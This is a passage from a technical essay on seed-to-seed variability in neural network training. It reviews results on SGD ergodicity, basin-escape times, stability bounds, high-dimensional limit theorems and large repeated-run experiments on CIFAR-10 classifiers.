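(α − 1)/α × (v + r) + Dα/(α − 1)

where v is the variance of the starting weights, r is the mean square of the true weights and D is the variance of the noise in the data. With α = 2 and r = D = 1, a model that starts with all weights at zero ends with an error of 2.5. If the starting weights have variance 1, the error is 3. With half as many weights as examples the error is 2 wherever training starts. Simulations with 1,000 training examples, averaged over ten runs, agreed with the formulas.

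So the starting point has a permanent effect, but a developer can still forecast the test error, because the formula contains only the variance of the starting weights, which is part of the recipe, not the particular values a seed produces. For large models of this kind, runs with different seeds keep traces of their different starting points but end with almost the same error. Ergodicity is thus sufficient but not necessary for predicting an average. Weight decay would restore ergodicity here, because it shrinks the weights in every direction, including those the data do not constrain.

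### Where endless training would lead

If the noise is strong enough to carry runs over every barrier, the share of runs that first enters each basin eventually stops mattering. In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) work out the share that each basin holds in the long run. They use large deviations theory, the mathematics of very improbable events, such as a long series of batches that all push the weights uphill.

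They assign a cost Bᵢⱼ to the passage from region i to region j, where the regions lie around points at which the true gradient is zero. The harder the climb against the gradient, the higher the cost. From region i, the chance that j is the next region a run visits is about exp(−Bᵢⱼ/η). Each region also has an energy Eᵢ, the total cost of the cheapest set of routes that leads into it from all the others. A region has low energy if it is easy to reach and hard to leave. When the learning rate is small, the long-run probability of region i is roughly proportional to

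exp(−Eᵢ/η)

Physicists use the same formula, the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution, for the states of a system at a fixed temperature. Here the learning rate takes the place of temperature. Runs spend nearly all their time near points of zero gradient, and much more time near minima than near saddle points, which are minima in some directions and maxima in others. As the learning rate falls, almost all the probability concentrates in the region with the lowest energy.

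If the noise follows the same bell curve everywhere, with variance σ² in each direction, the energy is 2/σ² times the loss. For two basins whose lowest losses differ by 0.1, with σ = 1, the formula favours the lower basin by a factor of e², or about 7, at a learning rate of 0.1. At 0.01, the factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Real gradient noise varies from place to place, and a run leaves a noisy basin more easily than a less noisy one, so the favoured region may not be the one with the lowest loss.

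The basin where long runs end up need not be the one with the best behaviour either. In the two-basin example, suppose that runs could cross between basins and that the basin with 20% success had the lower energy. With a small learning rate, nearly every run would end up in that basin if it went on long enough, and the population mean would approach 20%. But developers stop after a normal amount of training, so the population they sample would still have a mean of 62%.

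Azizian and colleagues assume that the noise acts in every direction at every point. Ordinary batch noise doesn't satisfy this in a network with more weights than training examples, because it comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, and there are too few of these to span every direction. If the network fits every example perfectly, all these gradients are zero and so is the noise.

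### How long a run takes to change basins

The time it takes to cross a barrier is an even greater obstacle. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, prove that the average number of steps before SGD reaches the lowest loss is about

exp(E/η)

where E depends on the loss, the noise and the starting point. They give upper and lower bounds that match in this exponential term. With bell-curve noise, escaping from a basin of depth H takes about exp(2H/(ησ²)) steps. For H = σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, that is e²⁰, or about 485 million steps. At 100 steps per second, the run would need 56 days. Halving the learning rate raises the number to e⁴⁰, and the time to about 75 million years.

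The team tested the formula on a function of two variables with three basins, using 500 runs at each of several learning rates. The logarithm of the average time rose almost linearly with 1/η, as predicted. The individual times were bimodal. Some runs went fairly directly to the lowest basin, while others first fell into a basin on the far side and had to climb out. Those detours contribute most to the average, so E depends on the worst trap a run is likely to meet rather than the easiest route.

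Large networks may partly avoid this problem. If every local minimum of the loss is also a global one, E is zero and the time no longer grows exponentially. Mathematicians have proved that some networks have this property. But this is only the time a run takes to reach some set of weights with the lowest loss. There may be many such sets that behave differently on new inputs, as the two clusters of BERT models did, and the result doesn't cover how long a run would take to visit them all.

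Rare events also follow a simple law once a chain has settled into its invariant distribution. Galatolo and Chrétien (2026), in *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems*, consider a small target region with probability p under that distribution. They prove that, as the target shrinks, the average time until a run enters it approaches 1/p steps, and the probability that the run has not entered it after t steps approaches e^(−pt). The result requires that the noise have a smooth distribution and that the weights tend to return from far away.

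If a region has a probability of one in 100,000, about 10% of runs will have visited it after 10,000 steps, 63% after 100,000 and 95% after 300,000. We can predict these shares, but not when a particular run will first visit the region. The standard deviation of that time is as large as its mean, and the expected remaining time is the same however long a run has gone without a visit. A new training run still depends on where it started, so the law applies only after that dependence has faded.

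### When only the losses are ergodic

Since the weights of different runs rarely mix, Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, make a weaker assumption. For a given training set, they suppose that the time average of the loss on any input z,

[ℓ(z, w₀) + ℓ(z, w₁) + … + ℓ(z, w_T₋₁)] / T

approaches the same value from almost every starting point. The weights themselves may stay in different regions for ever. This is plausible because many sets of weights compute the same function, for example those that differ only in the order of the internal units. Chandramoorthy and colleagues use the assumption to define statistical algorithmic stability, which concerns how much these time averages change when one training example does.

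The direct evidence comes from four runs of VGG16, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum, a batch size of 128 and a constant learning rate of 0.01. The runs followed clearly different paths in a two-dimensional map of the second layer's weights, but their test accuracies settled into the same range, as did the running averages of those accuracies.

Four runs are enough to show that the weights can differ while the accuracy agrees, but far too few to show that this always happens. If 12% of runs ended somewhere unusual (the share of BERT models in the small cluster), four runs would include none of them 60% of the time. Even if half of all runs were unusual, one in 16 such experiments would include none of them.

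Test accuracy is also a weak test of the assumption. The assumption concerns the loss on every input, but disagreements between runs on individual images largely cancel out in the accuracy. A stronger test would compare the runs' time-averaged losses image by image. The agreement on accuracy supports the narrower claim that accuracy has nearly the same long-run average in different runs, which is enough for forecasting accuracy.

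Chandramoorthy and colleagues suggest that a higher learning rate may make training more ergodic, because runs move between basins more often. They illustrate this with gradient descent on a single weight, without batch noise, from 100 random starting points. The runs settled at different minima when the learning rate was low and became chaotic when it was high. The Lyapunov exponents of the chaotic runs, which are averages along a run, were nearly the same for all starting points. Chaos makes a run's exact path impossible to forecast, but it can also spread runs enough that their averages agree.

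### Evidence from added noise

In *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients*, Naveh, Ben David and colleagues (2021) studied a form of training that is easier to analyse. At each step they computed the gradient on the whole training set, applied weight decay and added bell-curve noise of equal strength in every direction. For a small learning rate, the invariant distribution of this process has a known formula. They needed only what they call ergodicity in the mean, which requires the time average of the network's output on a test input to approach the average over all runs. Other features of the distribution, such as its spread, may take longer to agree or may never agree.

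To check this, they trained a small network 500 times. They cut the training period into windows, averaged the output over each window and over all the runs, and measured how much these averages varied between windows. If training is ergodic, the variance should be

σ²τ / (epochs per window × number of runs)

where σ² is the variance of a single output, τ is the autocorrelation time and an epoch is one pass through the data. Extra epochs and extra runs are interchangeable in this formula, which is exactly what ergodicity implies. The variance fell in proportion to the length of the window, as the formula requires.

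However, this check would not have detected runs that were stuck in a different basin throughout. Every window contained the same 500 runs, so any such runs would have shifted every window's average by the same amount, and the variance between windows would have fallen just as fast. In the two-basin example, each window's average would be about 62%, although no run ever crossed. Comparing the time averages of individual runs would have revealed the difference between basins.

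The paper's other results are more convincing. The theory gives a formula for calculating a very wide network's average output from the training data and settings, without training the network. For networks with more than about 500 internal units, the squared difference between this forecast and the measured averages fell in inverse proportion to the square of the width, as the theory predicts. A correction for finite width reduced it by another factor of more than ten. Such close agreement would have been a coincidence if runs had stayed in basins that depended on their starting weights. The outputs also settled faster than the weights, which fits the idea that a network's behaviour can be ergodic over a period too short for its weights to be.

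These experiments differ greatly from ordinary training. The small networks trained for two million epochs, although their losses levelled off after about 10,000. One of the image networks learned from only ten pictures. Unlike the noise in these experiments, the noise in SGD depends on the current weights and is stronger in some directions than in others. Naveh and colleagues argue that this difference matters little when the noise and the learning rate are small, but they did not test ordinary SGD for ergodicity.

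### Schedules and stages

All these results are for a constant learning rate, or one that settles at a constant value above zero. Dereich, Jentzen and Riekert (2026), in *Learning rate adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods*, note that the standard libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow use constant rates by default. They also point out that SGD and Adam don't converge unless the rate goes to zero, and many practitioners lower it during training. Lowering the rate changes the rule for the next step over time, so a single invariant distribution no longer describes the process.

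Lowering the rate makes runs more alike in the worked example with one basin, but in the example with two it tends to keep runs in different basins apart. With one basin, if the rate falls slowly enough from 0.1 to 0.001, the standard deviation of w shrinks from 0.23 to 0.02, both along a run and between runs. With two basins, each run also becomes steadier, but the 70-point gap between the basins remains, and a run becomes even less likely to leave the basin it is in.

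Using a score's fluctuation late in training to measure the noise between runs can be misleading. When the learning rate is close to zero, the score fluctuates little whether or not other seeds would have led to different results, so a stable score at the end of one run is no evidence that the next will give the same result.

The data often change during training too. A language model may be trained on general text, then on selected documents, then on examples of good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. Each stage has its own rule for the next step and therefore its own invariant distribution, if it has one. An average over an earlier stage describes models trained under a different rule. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so differences between runs carry through a stage into the next if the stage is too short for its starting point to stop mattering.

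## Proofs that aggregate outcomes stay close to their mean

A developer who can't repeat a run many times or rely on one long run might still be able to prove, before training, that chance will hardly affect the outcome. Some proofs bound how much any single training example or random choice can change the result. Others show that, in a very large model, the random effects on a few summary statistics cancel out.

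### Replacing one training example

In *Stability and Generalization* (2002), Bousquet and Elisseeff asked how much a trained model depends on any one of its training examples. Take a training set S of n examples, and let S′ be the same set with one example replaced. Training on the two sets gives final weights w_S and w_S′. As Chandramoorthy and colleagues state the definition, the training method is algorithmically stable with coefficient

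β = largest value of |ℓ(z, w_S) − ℓ(z, w_S′)|

where ℓ(z, w) is the loss on input z, and the maximum is over all inputs and all such pairs of sets. If β is small, a model has nearly the same loss on an example whether or not it trained on that example. Its training loss is then a good guide to its loss on new data, and the average gap between the two is at most β.

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, worked out such a coefficient for SGD, using losses averaged over its random choices. They compared two runs with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, one on S and one on S′. Suppose that the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), and that it changes by at most L when the weights move by one unit. If the learning rate η is small enough, a step on the same example never moves the two runs further apart. Only the replaced example can do that.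 With one example per step, it comes up in a fraction 1/n of steps on average and adds at most 2ηL to the distance each time. After T steps the average distance is at most 2ηLT/n, so the average losses differ by at most

2L²ηT/n

Here T/n is the number of passes through the data. With L = 1 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 after ten passes. After 100 passes it is 2, which is useless for a loss that always lies between 0 and 1.

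A neural network's loss is not convex, so a step on the same example can also push the two runs apart. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved a bound for this case that grows like T^q/n, with q below 1, but it requires the learning rate to fall in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number. If the rate is constant, the distance between the runs can grow at every step, and the one-bit experiments show how far apart two runs can end up.

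Even a perfect stability bound would not limit the spread between seeds. A training recipe could ignore its data and flip a coin to choose between two fixed models, one with a success rate of 90% and the other with 20%. Replacing a training example would change nothing, so β would be zero, as would the average gap between training and test loss. But runs with different seeds could still differ by 70 percentage points.

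### Stability of long-run averages

The bound for SGD gets worse with every pass because it follows the distance between two runs. Chandramoorthy and colleagues avoid this by comparing long-run averages, under their assumption that the average loss on each input is the same from almost every starting point. If ⟨ℓ_z⟩_S is the long-run average loss on input z after training on S, the coefficient of statistical algorithmic stability is

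β = largest value of |⟨ℓ_z⟩_S − ⟨ℓ_z⟩_S′|

The two runs may drift as far apart as they like, provided that their average losses stay close. For a randomly drawn training set, the team prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

test loss ≤ training loss + β + 2(nβ + M) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where both losses are long-run averages and M is the largest possible loss. Take n = 50,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.01. If β is 1/n, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 0.03. If β is 0.001, the bound is 0.74, which is hardly worth having. For the bound to tighten as the training set grows, β has to fall faster than 1/√n.

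A second theorem connects β with how quickly the loss stops depending on its past. Suppose that the distribution of the loss approaches its long-run form, and that the remaining difference shrinks by a factor λ at each step. The quantity 1 − λ is called the spectral gap. The theorem gives

β = O( D / (n(1 − λ)) )

where D measures how strongly the gradient depends on the input, and the O means "at most a constant times". The formula has a simple explanation. Replacing one of n examples changes the rule for each step by an amount of order 1/n. The effect of a change made k steps ago has faded to λᵏ of its original size, and 1 + λ + λ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − λ). This factor is 10 when λ is 0.9 and 10,000 when λ is 0.9999, so a recipe whose loss settles slowly has a much weaker guarantee.

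λ is hard to compute for a real network, so the team used the autocorrelation of the test loss along a run as a rough substitute. They trained VGG16 and ResNet18 image classifiers on versions of CIFAR-10 in which each label had a 0%, 10%, 17%, 25% or 50% chance of being corrupted. At each corruption level, they also compared 45 pairs of runs whose training sets differed in one example, averaging the test loss over 1,200 passes.

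The difference within pairs and the test error both grew with the share of corrupted labels. For ResNet18, ranking the five noise levels by autocorrelation gave the same order as ranking them by the gap between training and test loss. This match is notable because the gap did not grow steadily with the noise, but was largest at intermediate levels and smaller at 50%, where the network could no longer fit its training data well.

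Five noise levels on one dataset are weak evidence, and corrupted labels might affect the autocorrelation and the gap separately. The 45 pairs give only a lower bound on β, because β is a maximum over all inputs and all training sets. The paper describes the paired runs as random orbits, so some of the difference within pairs may come from the seeds rather than the replaced example.

### McDiarmid's inequality, applied to seeds

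To get from β to a bound that holds with high probability, Chandramoorthy and colleagues use McDiarmid's inequality. It concerns any quantity f that depends on N independent random inputs. If changing input i alone can never change f by more than cᵢ, then

P(|f − mean of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp( −2t² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + c_N²) )

In their proof, the inputs are the training examples and f is the gap between test and training loss. The inequality also applies when the training data is fixed and the inputs are the random choices of a run, in which case it limits how much outcomes vary between seeds. A run can end up far from the mean only if many small effects shift its outcome in the same direction, which is very unlikely when the choices are independent.

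Suppose a run uses 10,000 independent random batches and f is the model's final success rate. If no batch can change that rate by more than 0.0001, the sum in the inequality is 10,000 × 0.0001² = 0.0001. For a deviation of at least 5 percentage points from the mean, t is 0.05 and the exponent is −2 × 0.0025/0.0001 = −50. The probability of such a deviation is therefore at most 2e⁻⁵⁰, or about 4 in 10²². If each batch can change the rate by 0.001, the exponent is only −0.5. The bound is then 2e^(−0.5), or about 1.2, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

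| Largest possible effect of one batch | Bound on the probability of a 5-point deviation |
|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 4 × 10⁻²² |
| 0.03 points | 0.8% |
| 0.05 points | 27% |
| 0.1 points | no information |

A factor of ten in the effect of one batch thus makes the difference between near certainty and no information at all, and mathematics alone does not supply that number. (Shuffling complicates matters, since batches within one pass are not independent. The inequality still applies if each pass's shuffle counts as one input, but there are then fewer inputs, each with a larger possible effect.)

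The limited evidence suggests that individual batches have large effects. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, changing a single bit of the weights typically shifted final accuracy by about 0.3 points, and a different batch early in training changes the weights by far more than one bit. If each of 10,000 batches could change the accuracy by 0.3 points, McDiarmid's inequality would guarantee only that 95% of runs fall within 41 points of the mean, whereas the measured standard deviation was 0.26 points.

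So accuracy can be far steadier than the inequality guarantees. The inequality covers the case where the effects of all the changes add up, but in those experiments one tiny change produced most of the spread, and further changes added little.

The inequality fails for an outcome like recipe B's because the outcome really is not concentrated around its mean. A single early batch could change it by 100 points.

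Which of these cases applies to a given behaviour is an empirical question. Researchers could run a perturbation experiment, training two copies of a model identically except for one batch, and test both finished models for the behaviour. This would measure the typical effect of a batch at that stage of training. McDiarmid's inequality, however, requires the largest effect a batch could have under any combination of the other random choices, and no finite number of experiments can establish that.

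### Why noise averages out in least squares

Another approach is to show that an aggregate outcome approaches a fixed curve as the model and the dataset grow together. Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021) did this for least squares in *SGD in the Large*. In least squares, a model with d weights predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, and the loss is half the mean squared error over n training examples. They assume that d/n approaches a constant r as both d and n grow.

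They begin by rotating the coordinates so that, on average, training proceeds separately in each direction. Let νⱼ be the remaining error of the weights in direction j, and let σⱼ² be the steepness of the loss in that direction. If one unit of time is one pass through the data, the average rate of change of νⱼ² is approximately

−2γσⱼ²νⱼ² + 2γ²σⱼ²ψ/n

where γ is the learning rate and ψ is the current loss. There is also a term for noise in the training targets. The first term shown is the progress made by learning. The second is the error that random batches add, which is proportional to the loss because badly predicted examples produce large gradients. On top of this average change come random fluctuations, which make νⱼ² for any single direction hard to predict.

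The loss is the sum of contributions from all the directions, and their fluctuations largely cancel. In a simplified case where d directions contribute equally, and each contribution is the square of an independent bell-curve variable, the standard deviation of the sum is √(2/d) of its mean. That is 14% for 100 directions, 1.4% for 10,000 and 0.14% for a million.

In the limit, the loss follows the solution of a Volterra equation, in which the present value of a quantity depends on all its past values:

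ψ(t) = z(t) + rγ² ∫₀ᵗ h(t − s) ψ(s) ds

Here z(t) is the loss that training would reach without batch noise. The integral adds up the error that noise introduced at each earlier time s, and h describes how much of that error remains at time t. Batch noise therefore raises the whole curve but hardly makes one run differ from another. Paquette and colleagues point out that the continuous Gaussian approximation of SGD, even with matching covariance, has the right mean but greatly overestimates the fluctuations.

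The cancellation works only if no single example dominates any direction. The proof ensures this by assuming that the data have no preferred directions, which holds for independent Gaussian inputs. In simulations with only 1,000 examples, the curve matched SGD closely at several learning rates, even for a network with a random, fixed first layer, which violates the assumption.

*Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2022) relaxed the conditions on the data and extended the result from the loss to any quadratic function of the weights, such as their squared distance from the true values. Paquette and colleagues ran SGD ten times at each of several problem sizes, and the band containing 80% of runs narrowed around the predicted curve as the problem grew. In this theory, only quantities that combine many weights become predictable, while the individual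 weights remain random.

*Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* (Paquette, Adlam and colleagues, 2022) bounds the probability that the training or test loss ever strays from its predicted curve by more than a small amount over a fixed number of passes through the data. For a model with d weights, this probability is at most C/d^D. The exponent D can be as large as one likes, but C depends on D. The permitted deviation also shrinks as d grows, at best like 1/√d, which is about 0.013 for 6,000 weights. Since C has no stated value, the theorem does not give a numerical probability for any particular model.

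Their experiment is more informative. They trained a model to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-5M, a much larger collection of CIFAR-like images, using 6,000 trainable weights on top of a fixed random layer. Single runs of SGD matched the predicted curves. In this setting, the theory predicts both a single run and the mean of many, because the runs hardly differ.

### Summary statistics of neural networks

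Networks with trainable hidden layers are harder to analyse because their weights interact. *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) proves a general theorem about a fixed number of summary statistics, such as the total size of the weights or their overlap with the direction that separates two classes. The main condition is that each statistic's average change at each step depends only on the current values of these statistics, apart from errors that vanish as the dimension grows.

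If the statistics meet this condition and some technical ones, they follow a differential equation in the limit. In all the three mathematicians' examples, the main phase of training is random only in its starting values. Smaller random movements remain around the points where the equation's solutions come to rest. The noise can also change the equation itself. In their examples, this happens when the learning rate is proportional to 1/N, where N is the dimension of the data. At smaller rates, the statistics follow noise-free training.

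Results of this kind usually assume Gaussian data, but real data are not Gaussian. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that for a broad class of models the curve depends only on the mean and variance of the data. For example, inputs whose coordinates are +1 or −1 with equal probability give the same curve as Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.

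This works because these models respond to an input only through a few weighted sums of its d coordinates,

θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d

If no weight is much larger than 1/√d, each sum has many small, independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of the terms. Most of the proof shows that the weights stay spread out in this way during training.

The result fails when the starting weights are concentrated in a few coordinates. In the extreme case where θ₁ is 1 and the other weights are 0, the sum is x₁, so the exact distribution of x₁ matters. Gheissari and Jagannath give an example from phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements whose signs are unknown.

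They also show that the small random movements around resting points do depend on finer details of the data, and that these movements affect how a run escapes from a poor, unstable solution. Someone who knows only the mean and variance of the data could therefore forecast the main curve, but not necessarily the spread around a resting point or when a run escapes.

García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, study a network in which every input coordinate aᵢ has its own pair of weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. In its basic form, the output is

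u₁v₁a₁ + u₂v₂a₂ + … + u_d v_d a_d

This is still a weighted sum of the inputs, but the loss is no longer convex in the weights, because the weights multiply each other. The team prove that the loss and the average curvature of the loss landscape stay within C/d^ε of a deterministic curve, for any ε below ½, over a number of steps proportional to d. The probability of an exception falls faster than any power of 1/d. A numerical solver can compute the curve without any training runs. The result does not require a vanishingly small learning rate.

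The proof requires Gaussian inputs with uncorrelated coordinates and a fresh example at every step. It also assumes that the weights stay bounded, which the team verify only for small learning rates in a special case. In their simulations, runs with correlated inputs also drew closer together as d grew, so the result may hold for correlated inputs too.

### A small network that usually fails

Runs that follow the same deterministic equation can still end in different places, since they may start on different sides of a dividing line. Ben Arous and colleagues show this with a version of XOR ("exclusive or"), a problem that a network without a hidden layer cannot solve. The data form four clusters in N dimensions, centred on μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular. Points around μ and −μ have label 1, and points around ν and −ν have label 0. A network with four hidden units can separate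 the labels if each unit responds to a different cluster.

In a network with four hidden units, 22 summary statistics follow a deterministic equation, but the outcome still depends on the random starting weights. In the limit of many dimensions and tight clusters, a run has a 3/32 chance (about 9%) of reaching a good classifier, and otherwise approaches a solution with a substantial error rate. Simulations in 500 dimensions gave the predicted proportions.

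The fraction comes from the signs of the starting weights. Each hidden unit has an output weight. A unit whose output weight starts positive comes to respond to μ or −μ, and one whose output weight starts negative comes to respond to ν or −ν. Within each pair, the unit goes to the cluster that its random input weights already slightly favour. The main phase of training strengthens these initial tendencies and does not reverse them. All four clusters get a unit only if

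- two output weights start positive and two negative, which has probability 6/16
- the two positive units favour opposite clusters, which has probability 1/2
- the two negative units favour opposite clusters, which also has probability 1/2

and 6/16 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/32.

Increasing the dimension N doesn't make the result more predictable. A unit's initial overlap with a cluster centre shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but it is still equally likely to be positive or negative. The loss in least squares averages over thousands of small random contributions, whereas the result here depends on eight random signs, each with a large effect.

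A simpler example, with two clusters and two hidden units, shows how this affects an aggregate outcome. Half of all runs find the best classifier, and the other half misclassify half of the data. When the clusters are tight, the best classifier is almost always right, so the mean accuracy over many runs is about 75%, although no run scores close to that. The poor solutions are unstable, so a run may eventually leave them, but this takes much longer than the main phase of training and never happens if the data has no noise.

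Extra hidden units do help with XOR. For K units, Ben Arous and colleagues give the probability of success as

(1/2ᴷ) × Σ C(K, k) × (1 − 2^(1−k)) × (1 − 2^(1+k−K))

where k is the number of positive output weights, the sum runs from k = 2 to K − 2, and C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of K. The two brackets are the probabilities that the positive units do not all favour the same cluster, and that the negative units do not either.

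| Hidden units | Probability of a good solution |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4% |
| 8 | 62% |
| 16 | 96% |
| 32 | 99.96% |

A network that is much larger than its task requires is therefore very likely to succeed. But larger networks also have more to learn. Suppose the same rule held for 1,000 clusters and 4,000 hidden units, with each unit equally likely to settle on any cluster. A typical run would then leave about 18 clusters without a unit, with a standard deviation of about 4, so nearly every run would cover about 98.2% of the clusters, give or take 0.4 points. The missing clusters would differ from seed to seed, however, and a developer who cared about one particular cluster would face a 1.8% risk of losing it. The proofs do not cover this larger case, but it illustrates how a developer could predict an overall score almost exactly without knowing which skills a given run will lack.

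### How language models differ from these models

Large language models violate nearly every assumption in these proofs. They have many layers, whereas the networks described by summary statistics have one or two and, in the XOR example, a fixed number of hidden units. Language models also use attention, which lets each word's representation draw on the other words in the text. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues mention recent work on attention, but it covers single-layer or otherwise simplified models, and some of it covers only a few training steps.

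The proofs also assume Gaussian inputs, inputs with independent random coordinates, or data in which no example dominates. But in real text, words depend strongly on one another, and a rare fact may appear in only a handful of documents. A model's knowledge of that fact could depend on those few documents and when they come up in training, so there would be little averaging. The assumption of a fresh example at every step is more realistic, since developers often train a language model on most of its text only once or a few times. It doesn't fit fine-tuning with several passes over a small dataset, though, or reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs.

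The proofs also analyse plain SGD, but developers usually train language models with variants of Adam, which rescales each weight's step using its past gradients. The theorems describe the limit as the dimension goes to infinity. A language model has billions of weights, but without the constants in the bounds, nobody can tell whether that is enough for the limit to approximate a particular outcome well.

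The hardest assumption to replace is probably that the summary statistics form a closed system, meaning that their current values determine their next ones. In the solved examples, mathematicians know the correct answer in advance and can measure the weights' overlap with it. To forecast how often a language model will refuse harmful requests, they would need a manageable set of statistics that forms a closed system and also determines the refusal rate. The least-squares and two-layer proofs do not identify such a set or show whether one exists.

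## Thousands of repeated runs of image and text classifiers

The proofs cover simplified models, so measuring how much a working network's outcomes vary requires training it many times. Small image classifiers make this practical because a run can take less than a minute. Two researchers have done this on a very large scale and drawn nearly opposite conclusions from similar scores.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%. A gap that large between two methods would be enough to get a paper into a selective conference. In 500 longer runs, the spread stayed the same after accuracy had levelled off, and Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. He also suspected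 that researchers collectively search for lucky seeds without meaning to, because the main computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and reviewers favour high scores.

The gap is about what a bell curve would produce. Among 10,000 draws, the highest and lowest typically lie about 7.7 standard deviations apart, which here is 1.8 points. So the data contain no sign of exceptional seeds. They also don't show whether a high-scoring model is better in general or just happened to suit those test images.

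### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, set out to settle this. He trained a similar 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data, with 60,000 runs at each length. (Zero passes means an untrained network, which guesses.)

| Passes through the data | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
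|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

The 64-pass runs averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the highest-scoring exceeded 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than average. To test whether the highest-scoring runs had produced better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into odd-numbered and even-numbered halves, since a better model should do well on both.

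After 4 passes, runs that did well on one half usually did well on the other, but after 64 passes this link had almost disappeared. The best quarter of runs on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, those runs had scored about 0.27 points above average on the first half, so nearly all of their lead was luck. The single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

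A developer who trains this classifier many times and keeps the model with the highest test-set score therefore gains almost nothing, because that model will do about as well as any other on new images.

### Independent errors

The perturbation experiments did not show whether the disagreements between runs cancel out as independent coin flips would. With 60,000 runs, Jordan could check this image by image.

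Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. Errors are independent if a run's mistake on one image makes a mistake on any other neither more nor less likely. The number of mistakes is then like the result of tossing n coins, each with its own bias, and the variance of test accuracy is

(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)]

For example, 36.2% of the 64-pass runs classified image 776 correctly, and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of runs should classify both correctly. In fact 13,103 runs, or 21.83%, did so, about 80 fewer than expected, a difference well within chance. Out of roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from the prediction by more than two percentage points, and the two images in each of those pairs look alike.

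The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the 64-pass runs, close to the measured 0.149. It gives 0.22 points for the 4-pass runs, far below the measured 0.56. The 4-pass networks had not finished learning, and some were further along than others, which affected many images at once.

### Real differences and test-set noise

Even tiny correlations can matter when there are 50 million pairs to add up, so Jordan worked out how much real variation they imply. Imagine testing each model on an endless supply of new images of the same kind as the test set. The score would be its true accuracy. For a randomly drawn test set of n images, the expected variance between runs has two parts:

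(1 − 1/n) × variance of true accuracy + (1/n) × average variance of the error on one image

The second part is noise from the finite test set. It exists even though every model faces the same images, because each model has its own set of mistakes, and any given test set contains more of some models' mistakes than of others'. Subtracting it leaves an unbiased estimate of the real variance:

n/(n − 1) × [variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) × sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

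The bracket contains the measured variance minus the variance that independent errors would produce. For 64 passes, 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.0012, and the square root is 0.034. (Jordan's unrounded figures give 0.033.)

| Passes | Spread on the test set | Spread if errors were independent | Estimated spread in true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 points | 0.22 points | 0.52 points |
| 64 | 0.149 points | 0.145 points | 0.033 points |

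Real differences between models thus account for about 86% of the variance after 4 passes and 5% after 64. After 64 passes, someone who knows the mean can predict the next run's true accuracy to within about 0.07 points 95% of the time, and its score on the standard test set to within about 0.3 points.

A small standard deviation doesn't rule out rare bad runs. If one run in a thousand were a point worse and the rest were identical, the standard deviation would be only 0.032 points, almost exactly what Jordan estimated. But across the 60,000 runs, the best scored above 95% and the worst was only 1.4 points lower, so none fell below 93.5%. With 95% confidence, the chance of a run below 93.5% is therefore under 1 in 20,000. Few other experiments can limit the probability of crossing a threshold this tightly.

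Jordan found almost the same real spread, 0.034 points, in 1,000 runs of an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), he repeated the analysis for a much faster CIFAR-10 recipe, with 10,000 runs at each of six settings. The real spread was between 0.018 and 0.037 points, and the test-set variance was 18 to 50 times larger than the real variance. None of these runs lasted more than 20 passes, so the real spread seems to depend on how close training is to finished, not on how long it takes. These results successfully replicate the earlier finding, though the same researcher obtained them on the same images.

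### Forecasting the noise from one error rate

Measuring test-set noise in this way takes many runs, but for two-class problems Jordan also found a way to forecast it from a single error rate. His method relies on a regularity that Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, call class-wise calibration. Take all the images that 30% of runs label "cat". If the recipe is calibrated, 30% of those images really are cats, and the same goes for every category and every percentage:

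P(true class is c, given that a share q of runs answer c) = q

In a problem with two classes, positive and negative, the variance follows in three steps.

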